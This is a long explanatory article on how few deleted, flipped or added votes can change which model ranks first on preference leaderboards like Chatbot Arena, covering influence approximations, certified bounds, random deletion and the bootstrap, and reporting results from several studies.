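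Huang and colleagues get around the problem by comparing models in pairs. The membership of a top five changes only if a model inside it falls below one outside it, and the gap between two scores, unlike membership, changes smoothly. Their algorithm goes as follows.

1. Fit the scores to all the votes and note the top k models.
2. List every pair with one model inside the top k and one outside. With M models there are k(M − k) pairs, so checking the top five of 64 models means 295 pairs.
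3. Sort the pairs by score gap, smallest first.
4. For the first pair, compute the influence of every vote on the gap, including votes between other models, and select the most damaging ones up to the permitted share α.
5. Delete those votes and refit. If the two models have swapped, stop and report the votes. Otherwise move on to the next pair.

Starting with the closest pair saves time because a small gap usually takes few deletions to close. However, two established models with nearly equal scores may need dozens of deletions, while a new model with 30 wins and one loss can overcome a much larger gap if that loss is deleted. Since the program stops at the first swap it finds, it may miss a smaller set that would swap a pair it hasn't checked.

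The check is fast. Huang and colleagues tested both first place and the top five on about 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a personal computer. For N votes and P scores, the cost of testing a pair grows as

one fit + N log(αN) + NP² + P³

The logarithm comes from sorting the votes and P³ from inverting H. With a few dozen models and tens of thousands of votes, the running time is roughly proportional to the number of votes. AMIP's predictions of a change were also reliable. In all nine datasets tested, two of them from sport, refitting without the votes that AMIP flagged as enough to change first place did change it.

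### Votes that hide one another

AMIP can also fail in the other direction, because it adds up effects measured on the full data. For the earlier model with 30 wins and 3 losses against equal opponents, the formula gives each loss an effect of 0.33, so deleting all three should raise the score by 1.0. If a rival leads by 1.5, AMIP predicts that the ranking will not change, but deleting the third loss leaves the model undefeated and moves it to first place.

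An analyst who refits anyway will discover this. Huang and colleagues give two versions of their procedure. One refits only when the estimate predicts a swap, and the other, offered as an option, always refits. In a case like this, the verdict depends on which version the analyst uses.

A refit doesn't help if the sorting picked the wrong votes. This can happen through masking, when several data points have a large joint effect although none looks important alone. Huang, Burt and colleagues demonstrated it with a regression, which fits a straight line to points on a plot. They scattered 1,000 points around a downward-sloping line, then added ten distant points that changed the fitted slope from −0.99 to 0.52. Deleting one of the ten hardly moved the line, because the other nine still pulled it up. When AMIP was used to find the ten most damaging points, it selected a mixture of distant and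 ordinary ones, and the slope was still positive after the refit. Huang, Burt and colleagues also proved that if two such points lie far enough away, their separate effects shrink towards zero even when their joint effect stays large.

Some of AMIP's error arises even for a single deletion. A deleted vote takes its contribution to H with it, but the influence score leaves H as it was. The one-step Newton correction subtracts that contribution before inverting the matrix, which amounts to

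corrected influence = influence / (1 − h_n), where h_n = p_n(1 − p_n) x_nᵀ H⁻¹ x_n

The quantity h_n is the vote's leverage, which is close to zero when many other votes carry the same information and close to one when almost none do. For B's loss to C, the correction improves the estimate only slightly, from 0.0476 to 0.0481, against a true value of 0.0488.

The correction matters more for votes that connect parts of a leaderboard. In the earlier example, ten older and ten newer models are linked by only two votes, one won by each side. If the models' scores give each side an equal chance of winning either vote, the ordinary influence score predicts that deleting the older side's win will raise the newer models by 1. The corrected score predicts a rise of 2, but the true shift has no limit. The correction goes in the right direction but can still miss most of the effect.

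In linear regression, the correction gives the exact effect of deleting a single point. Huang, Burt and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ordinary points and one point a million units away. The fitted line ran almost straight through the distant point, so that point's residual (its distance from the line) and influence score were both tiny. AMIP therefore picked an ordinary point to delete, while the corrected method picked the distant one. With ten distant points, the corrected method failed too, because it measures each point's effect separately and adds up the results.

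Greedy search deals with masking more directly. The analyst deletes the most damaging point, refits, recomputes all the scores and repeats. For the model with 3 losses, the estimated effect of the next deletion climbs from 0.33 to 0.5 to 1 as the losses are removed, so the scores at least reflect the growing influence of those that remain. Of the methods that Huang, Burt and colleagues compared, only a greedy search that measures each single deletion exactly passed all their tests. It requires a refit after every deletion, so removing 1% of the Arena votes takes about 570 refits, which is feasible.

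Greedy search has not yet been properly tested on leaderboards. Huang and colleagues left it to future work, reasoning that they only needed examples of fragility and already had them. Oyarhoseini and colleagues call their search greedy, but they choose the whole set before refitting, so their search is also vulnerable to masking. Greedy search can also fail when no member of a damaging group looks worth deleting first. Researchers have constructed datasets where this happens, though Huang, Burt and colleagues could not find a realistic one.

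### Proving that no small set exists

Showing that a conclusion is robust requires a lower bound, which is a proof that removing any set below a certain size cannot reverse it. Neither AMIP nor greedy search provides one, and published papers have overlooked this. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) cites a study of incarceration in the American South that used AMIP and reported that at least 19% of its data would have to be removed to change the result. Freund and Hopkins found a set of under 6% that was enough. Huang and colleagues' description of MT-Bench as "robust at the 1% level" can be misread the same way. It means that their search found no set that small, and they warn that it may have missed one.

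For the simplest studies, a computer can quickly find the smallest number of people whose removal changes the conclusion. Suppose a trial compares a treated group with an untreated one, and the treated group did better. The most damaging way to delete k people is to take the highest outcomes from the treated group and the lowest from the untreated group, so the computer only has to try every way of dividing k between the two groups. It can find the smallest k that changes the conclusion by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. Freund and Hopkins proved that this method always gives the minimum, and used it to find the exact number for the Mexican loan trial and six similar ones. The method can handle trials with millions of people.

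The problem is much harder for regressions with more variables. Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, studied a version that also allows deleting fractions of a data point. With n points and d coefficients, an exact algorithm can solve it in time that is a power of n, but the power grows with d. They proved that this growth is unavoidable under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in complexity theory. In a dataset of Boston house prices, they bounded the minimum deletion needed to overturn a result to within a factor of two for most regressions on two features, and proved that some conclusions would survive the loss of half the data.

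Freund and Hopkins took a more practical approach and used Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. Each data point gets a variable that is 1 if the point is kept and 0 if it is deleted, and the program searches for the fewest deletions that reverse the sign of a coefficient. It rules out many sets of deletions at once by showing that none of them could beat the best set found so far. If the program finishes, the answer is exact, and it usually finished when there were two or three coefficients. On the incarceration data, which has 48 coefficients, it found a small damaging set but no useful lower bound on how small such a set could be.

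*Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) gave the first useful lower bounds for regressions of that size. Its algorithm, ACRE, splits the effect of deleting k points into the sum of their influence scores and a remainder. Sorting the scores gives the exact maximum of the sum, and ACRE computes an upper bound on the remainder for any set of k points. If that maximum and that bound together are too small to reverse the conclusion, no set of k points can reverse it. A second version, OHARE, handles data with categories such as countries or regions. The table compares some of its certified minimums with the smallest sets that AMIP and a greedy search found.

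| Regression | Data points | AMIP | Greedy search | Certified minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do dictatorships overstate economic growth? | 3,895 | 136 | 110 | 29 |
| Cash transfers, non-poor households, one period | 4,543 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers, poor households, one period | 10,368 | 570 | 555 | 178 |
| Oregon experiment, share in good health | 23,361 | 257 | 257 | 77 |

In the second row the bounds meet, so five is the exact answer. In the first, the true minimum lies between 29 and 110. That study had reported that AMIP needed at least 5% of the data, or about 195 points, but the certified lower bound allows for a far smaller number. Rubinstein and Hopkins proved that their bounds nearly meet when the data come from well-behaved distributions. According to *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025), whether ACRE's bounds stay tight for regressions that really are fragile is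 an open question.

No published method of this kind covers logistic regression, or the Bradley-Terry model, which is a special case of it. Rubinstein and Hopkins mention logistic regression only as something their work might lead to. One obstacle is that a Bradley-Terry fit has no exact formula for the result of a deletion. Linear regression has one because its information matrix depends only on which points remain, but the Bradley-Terry matrix also depends on the win probabilities, which change with every deletion. Another obstacle is that ACRE's bounds are poor when a deletion could empty a category, which is why OHARE was needed, and a leaderboard's only variables are categories, one for each model.

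The most closely related method is for linear classifiers, which sort inputs into classes with a weighted sum. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on how much training data an attacker must tamper with to change the classification of one chosen input. Finding the exact amount is NP-hard. On a census dataset, the lower bound was above 500 for 5% of the inputs, but the median was 0, so the bound guaranteed nothing for at least half of them. A bound on one classification also would not show which of two models has the higher score.

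Brute force can still prove whether a ranking is sturdy against the removal of very small sets of votes. The Arena data contain 6,048 kinds of vote. At one second per fit, an analyst could refit the scores in under two hours, dropping one vote of each kind in turn, and establish whether any single vote decides first place. Checking every set of two would take about a day on 200 machines. For sets of three or more, an analyst with today's methods can prove that a leaderboard is fragile but not that it is sturdy, except in special cases such as two models compared only with each other.

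## How many votes decide which language model ranks first?

Huang and colleagues found that deleting two of the 57,477 votes in a public release of Chatbot Arena data made the top two models switch places. In the eight other datasets they tested the same way, changing the leader took between 6 and 92 deletions.

A companion to the Chatbot Arena dataset contains 49,938 comparisons judged by language models. Three more datasets come from offshoots of the site: Vision Arena, where users ask about images; Webdev Arena, where they request web pages; and Search Arena, where they put questions to models with web search. MT-bench is smaller and more controlled, with 80 fixed questions, six models and 58 expert annotators, most of them graduate students. It also has a version with AI judges. For comparison, Huang and colleagues added NBA games from every season, covering 50 teams, and four seasons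 of matches between leading tennis players.

| Dataset | Judges | Comparisons | Drop count | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | none | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | people | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | people | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | people | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
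| MT-bench | AI | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| Tennis | none | 278 | 6 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | people | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

Each drop count is an upper bound on the true minimum.

Measured by the share of votes that decides first place, MT-bench looks almost 800 times as sturdy as Chatbot Arena. Part of this gap arises because MT-bench compares six models and Chatbot Arena compares 64. If all pairs met equally often, 60% of comparisons among six models would involve at least one of the top two, against 6% among 64 models. Counting only those comparisons, the shares are roughly 4.6% for MT-bench and 0.06% for Chatbot Arena, so a gap of about 80 times remains. MT-bench's expert annotators and carefully written questions may explain some of it.

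In the basketball data, 17 of nearly 110,000 game results decide which team the Bradley-Terry model ranks first. Game results don't depend on votes, which suggests that the fragility has little to do with AI or with careless voters. The model gives the top teams very close scores, as it does the top chatbots.

### Two upset losses

In one of the two decisive votes, a user preferred an answer from Vicuna-13B to one from GPT-4-0125-preview, a much stronger model. The user had asked how to write Python classes that other people could install with pip, Python's package installer. GPT-4 gave a full guide, from setting up folders to publishing the package, while Vicuna gave a shorter outline that broke off in the middle of a word.

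The other vote came from a computer science student who wanted ideas for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV. The student preferred the answer from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th, to the one from GPT-4-0125-preview. GPT-4 suggested projects including a memory allocator, a compiler and a physics engine, while StripedHyena suggested chatbots, recommendation systems and fraud detection, which people often build in other languages.

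Deleting these votes swaps GPT-4-0125-preview with GPT-4-1106-preview. Huang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which model led beforehand, but the responses they print show that GPT-4-0125-preview lost both votes. Deleting a model's losses can only raise it relative to the others, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have moved from second to first. The two models are versions of the same product released less than three months apart. The numbers in their names are their release dates, 6 November 2023 for 1106 and 25 January 2024 for 0125.

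Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of responses to GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, and asked how easy they were to tell apart. It rated the pairs 4.5 and 5 out of 5, where 5 means one response is clearly better, and preferred GPT-4's response in both. Huang and colleagues suggest treating the votes as outliers, cases where a user chose differently from most people. That seems likely, although they asked only one AI judge and always listed GPT-4's response first. The users may also have had good reasons for their votes, since a student who hopes to work in AI might well want AI projects on a CV.

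Other votes might also work in place of these two, because any other loss to the same opponent would have the same effect and losses to other weak models have similar effects.

It is also partly luck that deleting just two votes was enough to change which model ranked first. Each of the 64 models appears in about 1,800 votes on average. For two equally good models with that many votes, mostly in matchups against models of equal strength, the standard error of the score gap is about 0.067. Deleting a loss that had only a 10% chance of happening narrows the gap by about 0.002, so closing a gap of one standard error takes about 33 deletions. A gap small enough for two deletions to close would arise only about one time in twenty. If the site had released its data a week earlier or later, the number of deletions needed might easily have been 20 or 30, which would still be under 0.1% of the votes.

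### Other cutoffs, and AI judges

Huang and colleagues also looked for the fewest votes they could delete to change which models are in the top 3, 5, 10 or 20 on Chatbot Arena.

| Top-k set | Drop count, human votes | Drop count, AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Top 3 | 29 | 24 |
| Top 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Top 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Top 20 | 1 | 2 |

In the human votes, deleting a single win by Google's Gemini Pro over Mixtral 8x7B, the model just below it, changed the top ten. Deleting three wins by fifth-placed Qwen1.5-72B-chat over GPT-4-1106-preview changed the top five. Changing the top three took 29 deletions, all of them losses by a single Mistral model, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found the top three hardest to change. As the theory predicts, the number of deletions needed depends on the gap between the models on either side of the cutoff and does not steadily rise or fall with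 the size of the top group.

Every vote deleted in these tests involved at least one of the two models that swapped ranks. Votes between other models can affect the gap between those two only indirectly, so they are rarely among the most influential.

Replacing human voters with a language model doesn't reliably make a ranking harder to overturn. On Chatbot Arena, rankings based on human votes were easier to overturn for the top 1, 5 and 20, while those based on AI judgements were easier to overturn for the top 3. On MT-bench, the AI-judged ranking was easier to overturn at every cutoff tested.

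### Removing the close rivals

If first place is fragile because two models are nearly tied, removing one of them should make the leader harder to displace. Huang and colleagues removed every vote involving GPT-4-1106-preview, and then had to delete 38 of the remaining votes to change the leader. When they removed all the models in second to fifth place, they had to delete 63.

The paper describes GPT-4-1106-preview as the second-placed model, but if GPT-4-0125-preview lost the two decisive votes, GPT-4-1106-preview must have been first. This makes little difference to the test because the two models had almost the same score, so whichever one stayed was about equally far ahead of third place.

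Close rivals explain much of the fragility, since the count rose from 2 to 38. But even with its four nearest rivals removed, the leader's margin was only 63 votes, or 0.1% of the original file. The test may understate the margin somewhat, because removing the rivals also removes the leader's games against them. That leaves less data behind its score and gives each remaining vote more influence.

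### A second search finds different numbers

In May 2026, Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven of the nine datasets and also tried flipping votes and adding new ones. They stopped each search when the changes reached 5% of the data. The last column gives the smallest number of added votes that changed which model ranked first.

| Dataset | Drops, Huang and colleagues | Drops, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Flips | Additions |
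|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 50 | 25 | none found |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 179 | 12 | none found |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 | 92 | 46 | none found |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| Tennis | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Both teams count ties the same way, so they should get the same scores on the same data, and the treatment of ties does not explain the differences. Where the teams report dropping different numbers of votes, the smaller number is the better upper bound on how many must be dropped to change which model ranks first.

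The difference on Chatbot Arena probably comes from some detail of data preparation or fitting software rather than from the approximation. Both searches sort votes by influence score, and these scores are very accurate when only a few votes are deleted from models with thousands. Given the same fit, the searches should have picked the same two votes. The lead is so narrow that a shift of less than 0.01 in the score gap could raise the number of deletions needed from two to five.

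On Webdev Arena, a small shift cannot explain the tenfold difference between estimates of 18 and 179 deleted votes. A runner-up's loss to a weaker model is the less likely result, so deleting that vote narrows the gap at least half as much as flipping it. If the runner-up has enough such losses, the number of deletions needed to change the leader should be at most a few times the number of flips. Flipping 12 votes is enough, which is consistent with 18 deletions but not 179, so the search that returned 179 probably chose poor votes to delete.

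The three flips on Chatbot Arena are also more than needed. Two are enough, because turning the two decisive losses into wins moves the scores further than deleting them does.

The failed searches for additions do not show that new votes cannot change the leader. Adding a win for the runner-up over the leader has at least half the effect of any single flip. If 25 flips change first place on Vision Arena, about 50 such additions should too, and the 5% limit allowed nearly 1,500. Presumably the searches failed because the program could add each kind of vote only once, or had some similar restriction.

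The matching counts of 92 on MT-bench provide less confirmation than two independent counts would, because both teams rely on nearly the same influence scores. Both would miss a smaller set of votes that can't be found with those scores.

### The rest of the order

The top-ranked model can change while the rest of a leaderboard stays almost the same. Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured how much the order changed with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap. It equals 1 if no pairs swap and 0 if half of them do.

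Flipping 30 Chatbot Arena votes, chosen to disturb the whole ranking as much as possible, lowered Kendall's τ between the original and new rankings to about 0.985. Deleting 30 votes chosen for the same purpose lowered it to about 0.994. With 64 models there are 2,016 pairs, so the flips reversed the order of about 15 pairs and the deletions about 6. Nearly all pairs kept their original order. The tennis ranking was far less stable. With only 278 matches among ten players, 30 flips brought τ close to zero.

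### Removing a whole model

Removing one model, along with every vote it took part in, can change the ranking more than removing or flipping any of these small sets of votes. For each dataset, Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the model whose removal they predicted would change the order most. On Chatbot Arena, this deleted about 6% of the data, moved 28 of the other models (one of them by ten places), and made five changes to the membership of the top ten. About 29 pairs of models swapped order, roughly twice as many as with the 30 flips.

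On MT-bench, removing one model deleted 30% of the comparisons but didn't change the order of the other models. In the basketball data, removing one team deleted 0.5% of the games and moved 27 teams, one by 13 places. Models with more votes tended to affect the rankings more, but the correlation was moderate (0.41).

If the Bradley-Terry model described the votes perfectly, removing a language model would leave less information about the others without favouring any of them. Models with similar scores might still swap places by chance. A shift of ten places could also be chance if many models have similar scores. Or it could mean that some models do unusually well or badly against the removed one, which a single score per model cannot represent.

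*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena between January 2024 and April 2025 and found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models to users, although its official list of retired models named only 47. This affected 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of models with downloadable weights. Many of the authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the site.

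A retired model keeps its old votes but gets no new ones. This matters because users' prompts have changed. Singh and colleagues found that the share of non-English prompts rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but was retired before Russian prompts became common keeps a score based mostly on English prompts.

Singh and colleagues simulated how retiring a model affects a leaderboard, using four models, two kinds of task and 2,000 votes. Most early votes were on one task and most later votes were on the other. Model B had a 90% chance of beating model D on the early task but only a 20% chance on the later one. When D left halfway through, the fitted ranking placed A and D lower and B and C higher than when all four models stayed to the end. The simulation used win rates chosen to vary sharply by task, so it shows that retirement can reorder a leaderboard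 but doesn't measure how often this happens.

They also found that some companies could test models privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta had 27 private variants on the site leading up to the release of Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants each get 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error of each score is about 6 points on the site's chess-style scale. The highest of the 27 scores will then be about 13 points too high on average, by luck alone. A company that publishes only that score gets an inflated rating without removing any votes.

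### Careless and injected votes

Votes can also be bad from the start. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced more than 5,000 votes, 10% of the same Chatbot Arena release, with random choices. They followed three models that ranked between 21st and 39th. One rose five places, another fell five and the third did not move. Together these models appear in less than 10% of the data, so their ranks were probably easier to disturb than those of models with more votes.

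*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated adding dishonest votes to about 1.7 million real ones. A few hundred were enough to raise a model's rank, and 20,000, a little over 1% of the total, raised it by about ten places. Huang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that injected votes can change the top of the ranking, but the models in Min and Pang's main experiments started far lower, many around 90th place.

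These numbers are far larger than two, mainly because only the analyst can look back over all the votes and pick the most damaging ones. Careless votes are spread across the leaderboard and partly cancel out, and a cheat can vote only on the pairs the site offers.

### How close are today's leaders?

The tests on Chatbot Arena used old data, a release of 57,477 votes that was only part of what the site held. The site had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024 and, according to Zhao and colleagues, just over two million by that October. The two-vote result therefore applies to the released data and not to the public leaderboard, which used many more votes.

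The models in it are also long out of date. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records new models joining at least one of the site's leaderboards on four consecutive days in mid-October 2026. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese news site IT之家, lists two Google models as the leaders in the week to 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon with 1520. Only two points separated the models in seventh to tenth place.

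The gap between first and second place changes quickly. In early September, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 first with 1507 points from 27,189 votes, 2 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which had 1505 from 72,099. By mid-October, the leader was 18 points ahead, 1525 to 1507 (杨, 2026, *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜*).

In September, Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.6 by two points, a score gap of about 0.0115. If Claude Fable 5 mostly faced models of similar strength, deleting one of its wins would lower its score by about 0.00007. By this rough estimate, deleting about 160 wins would put Claude Opus 4.6 first. Because the site rounds scores to whole points, the true number could be from about 80 to 240. The estimate also ignores the extra weight that the site may give to votes on rarely shown pairs.

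That is far more than two, but only about 0.6% of the leader's own votes. If the leader had the same number of votes, overturning a 7-point lead like November's would take about 550 deletions, and overturning an 18-point lead like October's would take about 1,400.

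## If random deletions change little, why should the worst deletion matter?

Huang and colleagues also deleted votes at random. They removed 1% of the comparisons from each of their nine datasets, refitted the scores, and repeated this 100 times per dataset. On eight datasets the leader stayed first every time. On Chatbot Arena's human votes it stayed first in 77 of the 100 trials, and in 97 of 100 when they removed only 0.1%. Yet deleting two well-chosen votes from that same dataset can change the leader.

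Deleting those two votes caused almost none of the 23 failures, since a random 1% of the votes includes both only about once in 10,000 tries. The leader lost first place because it was barely ahead, and a slight imbalance among the 575 deleted votes could move it to second.

The trials even show roughly how small the lead was. When an analyst deletes a share α of the votes at random, the result typically moves by

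standard error × √(α / (1 − α))

which at 1% is a tenth of a standard error. A leader that is 0.07 standard errors ahead should survive about 76% of the 1% trials and 99% of the 0.1% trials, close to what Huang and colleagues observed.

Randomly deleting 1% of the votes is therefore a very easy test to pass. A leader 0.3 standard errors ahead would stay first in all 100 trials nearly nine times in ten. If its true lead is no larger than that, a fresh set of votes of the same size would put it second nearly four times in ten. Random deletion would have to remove half the votes to produce as much variation as a new sample. The perfect results on the other eight datasets are weak evidence that their leaders are better.

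Statisticians usually measure that variation with the bootstrap. They draw as many votes at random as the dataset holds, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some votes appear twice and others not at all. Then they refit the scores and repeat the process many times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval, which estimates how far a score would move if another crowd of the same kind had voted. Worst-case dropping measures how much the conclusion depends on a few of the votes actually cast.

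### Signal, noise and shape

Broderick and colleagues showed that both measures depend on the same underlying quantity. They split the problem into three parts. The signal is the size of the change that would reverse the conclusion, which for "A ranks above B" is the score gap. The noise comes from the influence scores ψ_n of the N votes:

noise = √(N Σ ψ_n²)

It is large when individual votes pull the result strongly in opposite directions, and dividing it by √N gives the standard error. The shape is the sum of the most damaging influence scores, up to a share α of the votes, divided by the noise. AMIP's estimate of the worst possible change is then the noise times the shape, so it predicts a reversal when

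signal / noise ≤ shape

By the usual 95% standard, the same conclusion is statistically significant when signal / noise is greater than 1.96 / √N.

The shape can never exceed √(α(1 − α)). Multiplying each influence score by N and dividing it by the noise makes the average squared score 1. The scores add up to zero, so if the deleted votes have an average score of −m, the remaining votes average αm / (1 − α). The average squared score is then at least αm² / (1 − α). Since it equals 1, m is at most √((1 − α) / α). The shape equals αm, which gives the limit. A dataset reaches the limit only if the deleted votes all share one score and the remaining votes all share another.

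At α = 1%, the limit on the shape is 0.0995. Broderick and colleagues simulated common cases and got a shape of 0.0266 when the influence scores follow a normal distribution and 0.0022 when they follow a Cauchy distribution, which has many extreme values. Extreme values lower the shape, but outliers make a conclusion fragile mainly by raising the noise.

With 57,477 votes, a result is significant if its signal-to-noise ratio exceeds 0.0082. If the ratio is also below the shape, deleting 1% of the votes can reverse the result. In the worst case, the shape is nearly 0.1.

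For votes between two evenly matched responses, the shape at 1% is only about 0.01, because every vote has nearly the same influence. This agrees with the earlier rule that the share to drop is 2p − 1. The shape is larger for a leaderboard. If 64 equally strong models meet equally often, only 6% of votes involve either of the top two, and the analyst can delete only those votes. The shape is then about 0.04, and deleting the worst 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes could overturn a lead of nearly ten standard errors, while deleting a random 1% moves the lead by a tenth of a standard error.

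### More votes, or a better model

As votes accumulate, the noise and the shape approach fixed values, while the ratio needed for significance keeps falling. The table assumes that influence scores are normally distributed.

| Votes | Signal / noise needed for significance | Largest lead the worst 1% can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.8 standard errors |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 2.7 standard errors |
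| 57,477 | 0.008 | 6.4 standard errors |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 27 standard errors |

With fewer than about 5,400 votes, any significant lead survives deleting the worst 1% of votes. With more votes, some significant leads don't survive, and the range of these leads widens as the dataset grows.

More data do protect against the loss of a fixed number of votes. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* proves this for ordinary linear regression. If the data points are independent and extreme values are rare, deleting any k of n points moves a coefficient by at most a constant times

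(k / n) × ln(en / k)

where e is 2.718. For 50,000 points, this bound is 55 times smaller for 5 deletions than for 500. It shrinks towards zero if k stays fixed while n grows. If k is a fixed share of n, however, the worst deletion always moves the result by some minimum amount, however large the sample. The same holds for votes between two responses, as the 2p − 1 rule implies.

A conclusion can be fragile even when the statistical model is correct. Broderick and colleagues simulated 5,000 points from a straight-line model with a slope of 0.5 and no abnormal points, then fitted the same kind of model to them. When the random errors were large compared with the spread of the predictor, AMIP predicted that deleting under 1% of the points would reverse the sign of the slope. In preference data, the noise comes mostly from people disagreeing with each other, and it remains even if the Bradley-Terry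 model describes them perfectly.

### Real samples do not lose exactly their worst votes

The obvious objection is that the analyst chooses which votes to delete after seeing the results. Next month's voters will differ from this month's in thousands of small ways, most of which will cancel out. There are 1.65 billion ways to remove two votes from the Chatbot Arena data, and ordinary sampling is no more likely to leave out a pair that changes the leader than any other pair.

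A more general version of the complaint rests on the classical framework that Abraham Wald set out in 1950, in which an estimate is good if it tends to be close to the truth. Such criteria don't depend on what "drives" an estimate, as noted in lecture slides from the American Economic Association. The slides don't discuss data dropping, but on this view a ranking that depends on two votes is no worse than an equally accurate one that depends on two thousand.

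Broderick and colleagues reply that the framework assumes a random sample from the population of interest, which researchers rarely have. Some people refuse to answer a survey, others have moved away, and records get garbled. The world also changes between the study and the decision based on it. In the abstract of a 2026 conference keynote, Huang and colleagues apply this to language models. The tasks behind a ranking aren't a random sample of future tasks, and people generalise anyway because they assume that a small departure from random sampling has a small effect. Worst-case dropping tests that assumption, but the bootstrap can't because it treats the votes as independent draws from the right population, even though one visitor may cast several votes and picks the prompts for all of them.

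Passing the worst-case test is informative. If no deletion of 1% of the data can reverse a ranking, it doesn't matter which 1% is missing or why. Failing is less informative, because it shows that a damaging deletion exists, but not that a similar one is likely to happen. However, analysts can rarely prove that a ranking passes.

But some realistic deletions would resemble the worst one. Broderick told MIT News (*Study*) that perhaps the users who cast the influential votes "mis-clicked or weren't paying attention". If a site tried to clean its data by discarding votes that most people would disagree with, it would delete upset losses, the votes that the search selects. It would delete them from both models' records, so the effect on the models' order would depend on which had more of them.

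Deleting votes also can't reproduce every effect of a change in who votes. The growth in non-English prompts on Arena affected far more than 1% of votes and brought kinds of votes that the older records may hardly contain. A ranking could stay the same under any 1% deletion and still not hold for the new users.

Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to treat results that fail the test as less likely to apply to somewhat different populations. They don't want researchers to throw those results out.

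### What a swap costs the user

If two models are nearly tied, choosing the wrong one does little harm. On Chatbot Arena, a lead of 0.07 standard errors is a score gap of about 0.005, so the better model would win about 501 of 1,000 decisive votes between the top two.

When both models have thousands of votes, a tiny drop count nearly always means a tiny gap like this one. A model with a short record, such as the newcomer with 30 wins and one loss, can have a tiny drop count despite a large gap. By the same rough assumptions as before, deleting the worst 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes, or 575 votes, could close a gap of about 0.65. With a gap that size, the leader would win roughly 66% of votes against the runner-up, a difference users would notice. A ranking that 575 deletions can reverse may therefore mislead users more than one that only two can reverse.

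So the two-vote result is harmless to someone choosing between those two models for general use, but it matters more to anyone who values first place itself. The Decoder notes in *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that companies use these rankings to market their models. A company that advertises its model as "number one" doesn't usually mention how small the lead was.

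Two models with equal scores can also differ on particular tasks. MIT News gives the example of a firm that wants a model to summarise sales reports. Broderick said that if first place depends on two or three votes, the firm can't assume the top model will keep outperforming the others once it is in use. That is true, but the firm couldn't safely assume this after a lead of several thousand votes either, because an average over everybody's prompts may not hold for sales reports, and a drop count doesn't measure whether it does.

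The Decoder's article includes no response from Arena to the study. It mentions only that in 2025 the company rejected separate accusations of favouring large developers. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University who wasn't involved in the work, praised it to MIT News and called common methods for aggregating preferences "very fragile". She also spoke of how few preferences could change a fine-tuned model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues did not measure this because they only refitted rankings and did not train language models.

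### Ranking by confidence interval

A site can also report near-equal models as tied. Under one of Arena's ranking rules, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. The top two models on Chatbot Arena have scores that differ by 0.07 standard errors, so their intervals overlap and they share first place whichever has the higher score.

Huang and colleagues repeated their search with this rule and counted how many deletions changed the group in first place.

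| Dataset | Drop count, highest score | Drop count, group tied for first |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 | 75 |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 125 |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 160 |
| Search Arena | 61 | 25 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 | 92 |
| MT-bench, AI judges | 40 | 40 |

The rule raised the drop count on four of the seven datasets, but the count for Chatbot Arena was still only 29 votes, or 0.05% of the data. On Search Arena the count fell. A model joins the tied group as soon as its interval touches the leader's, which can happen well before its score reaches the leader's. The rule replaces the sharp boundary between higher and lower scores with another sharp boundary between overlapping and non-overlapping intervals. A few deletions can still move a model across the new boundary if it is close to it.

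Crossing it has milder consequences, however. On Chatbot Arena, Vision Arena and Search Arena, the deletions added a model to the group in first place. A reader would learn that one more model might be the best, which is a smaller correction than learning that the winner is a different model.

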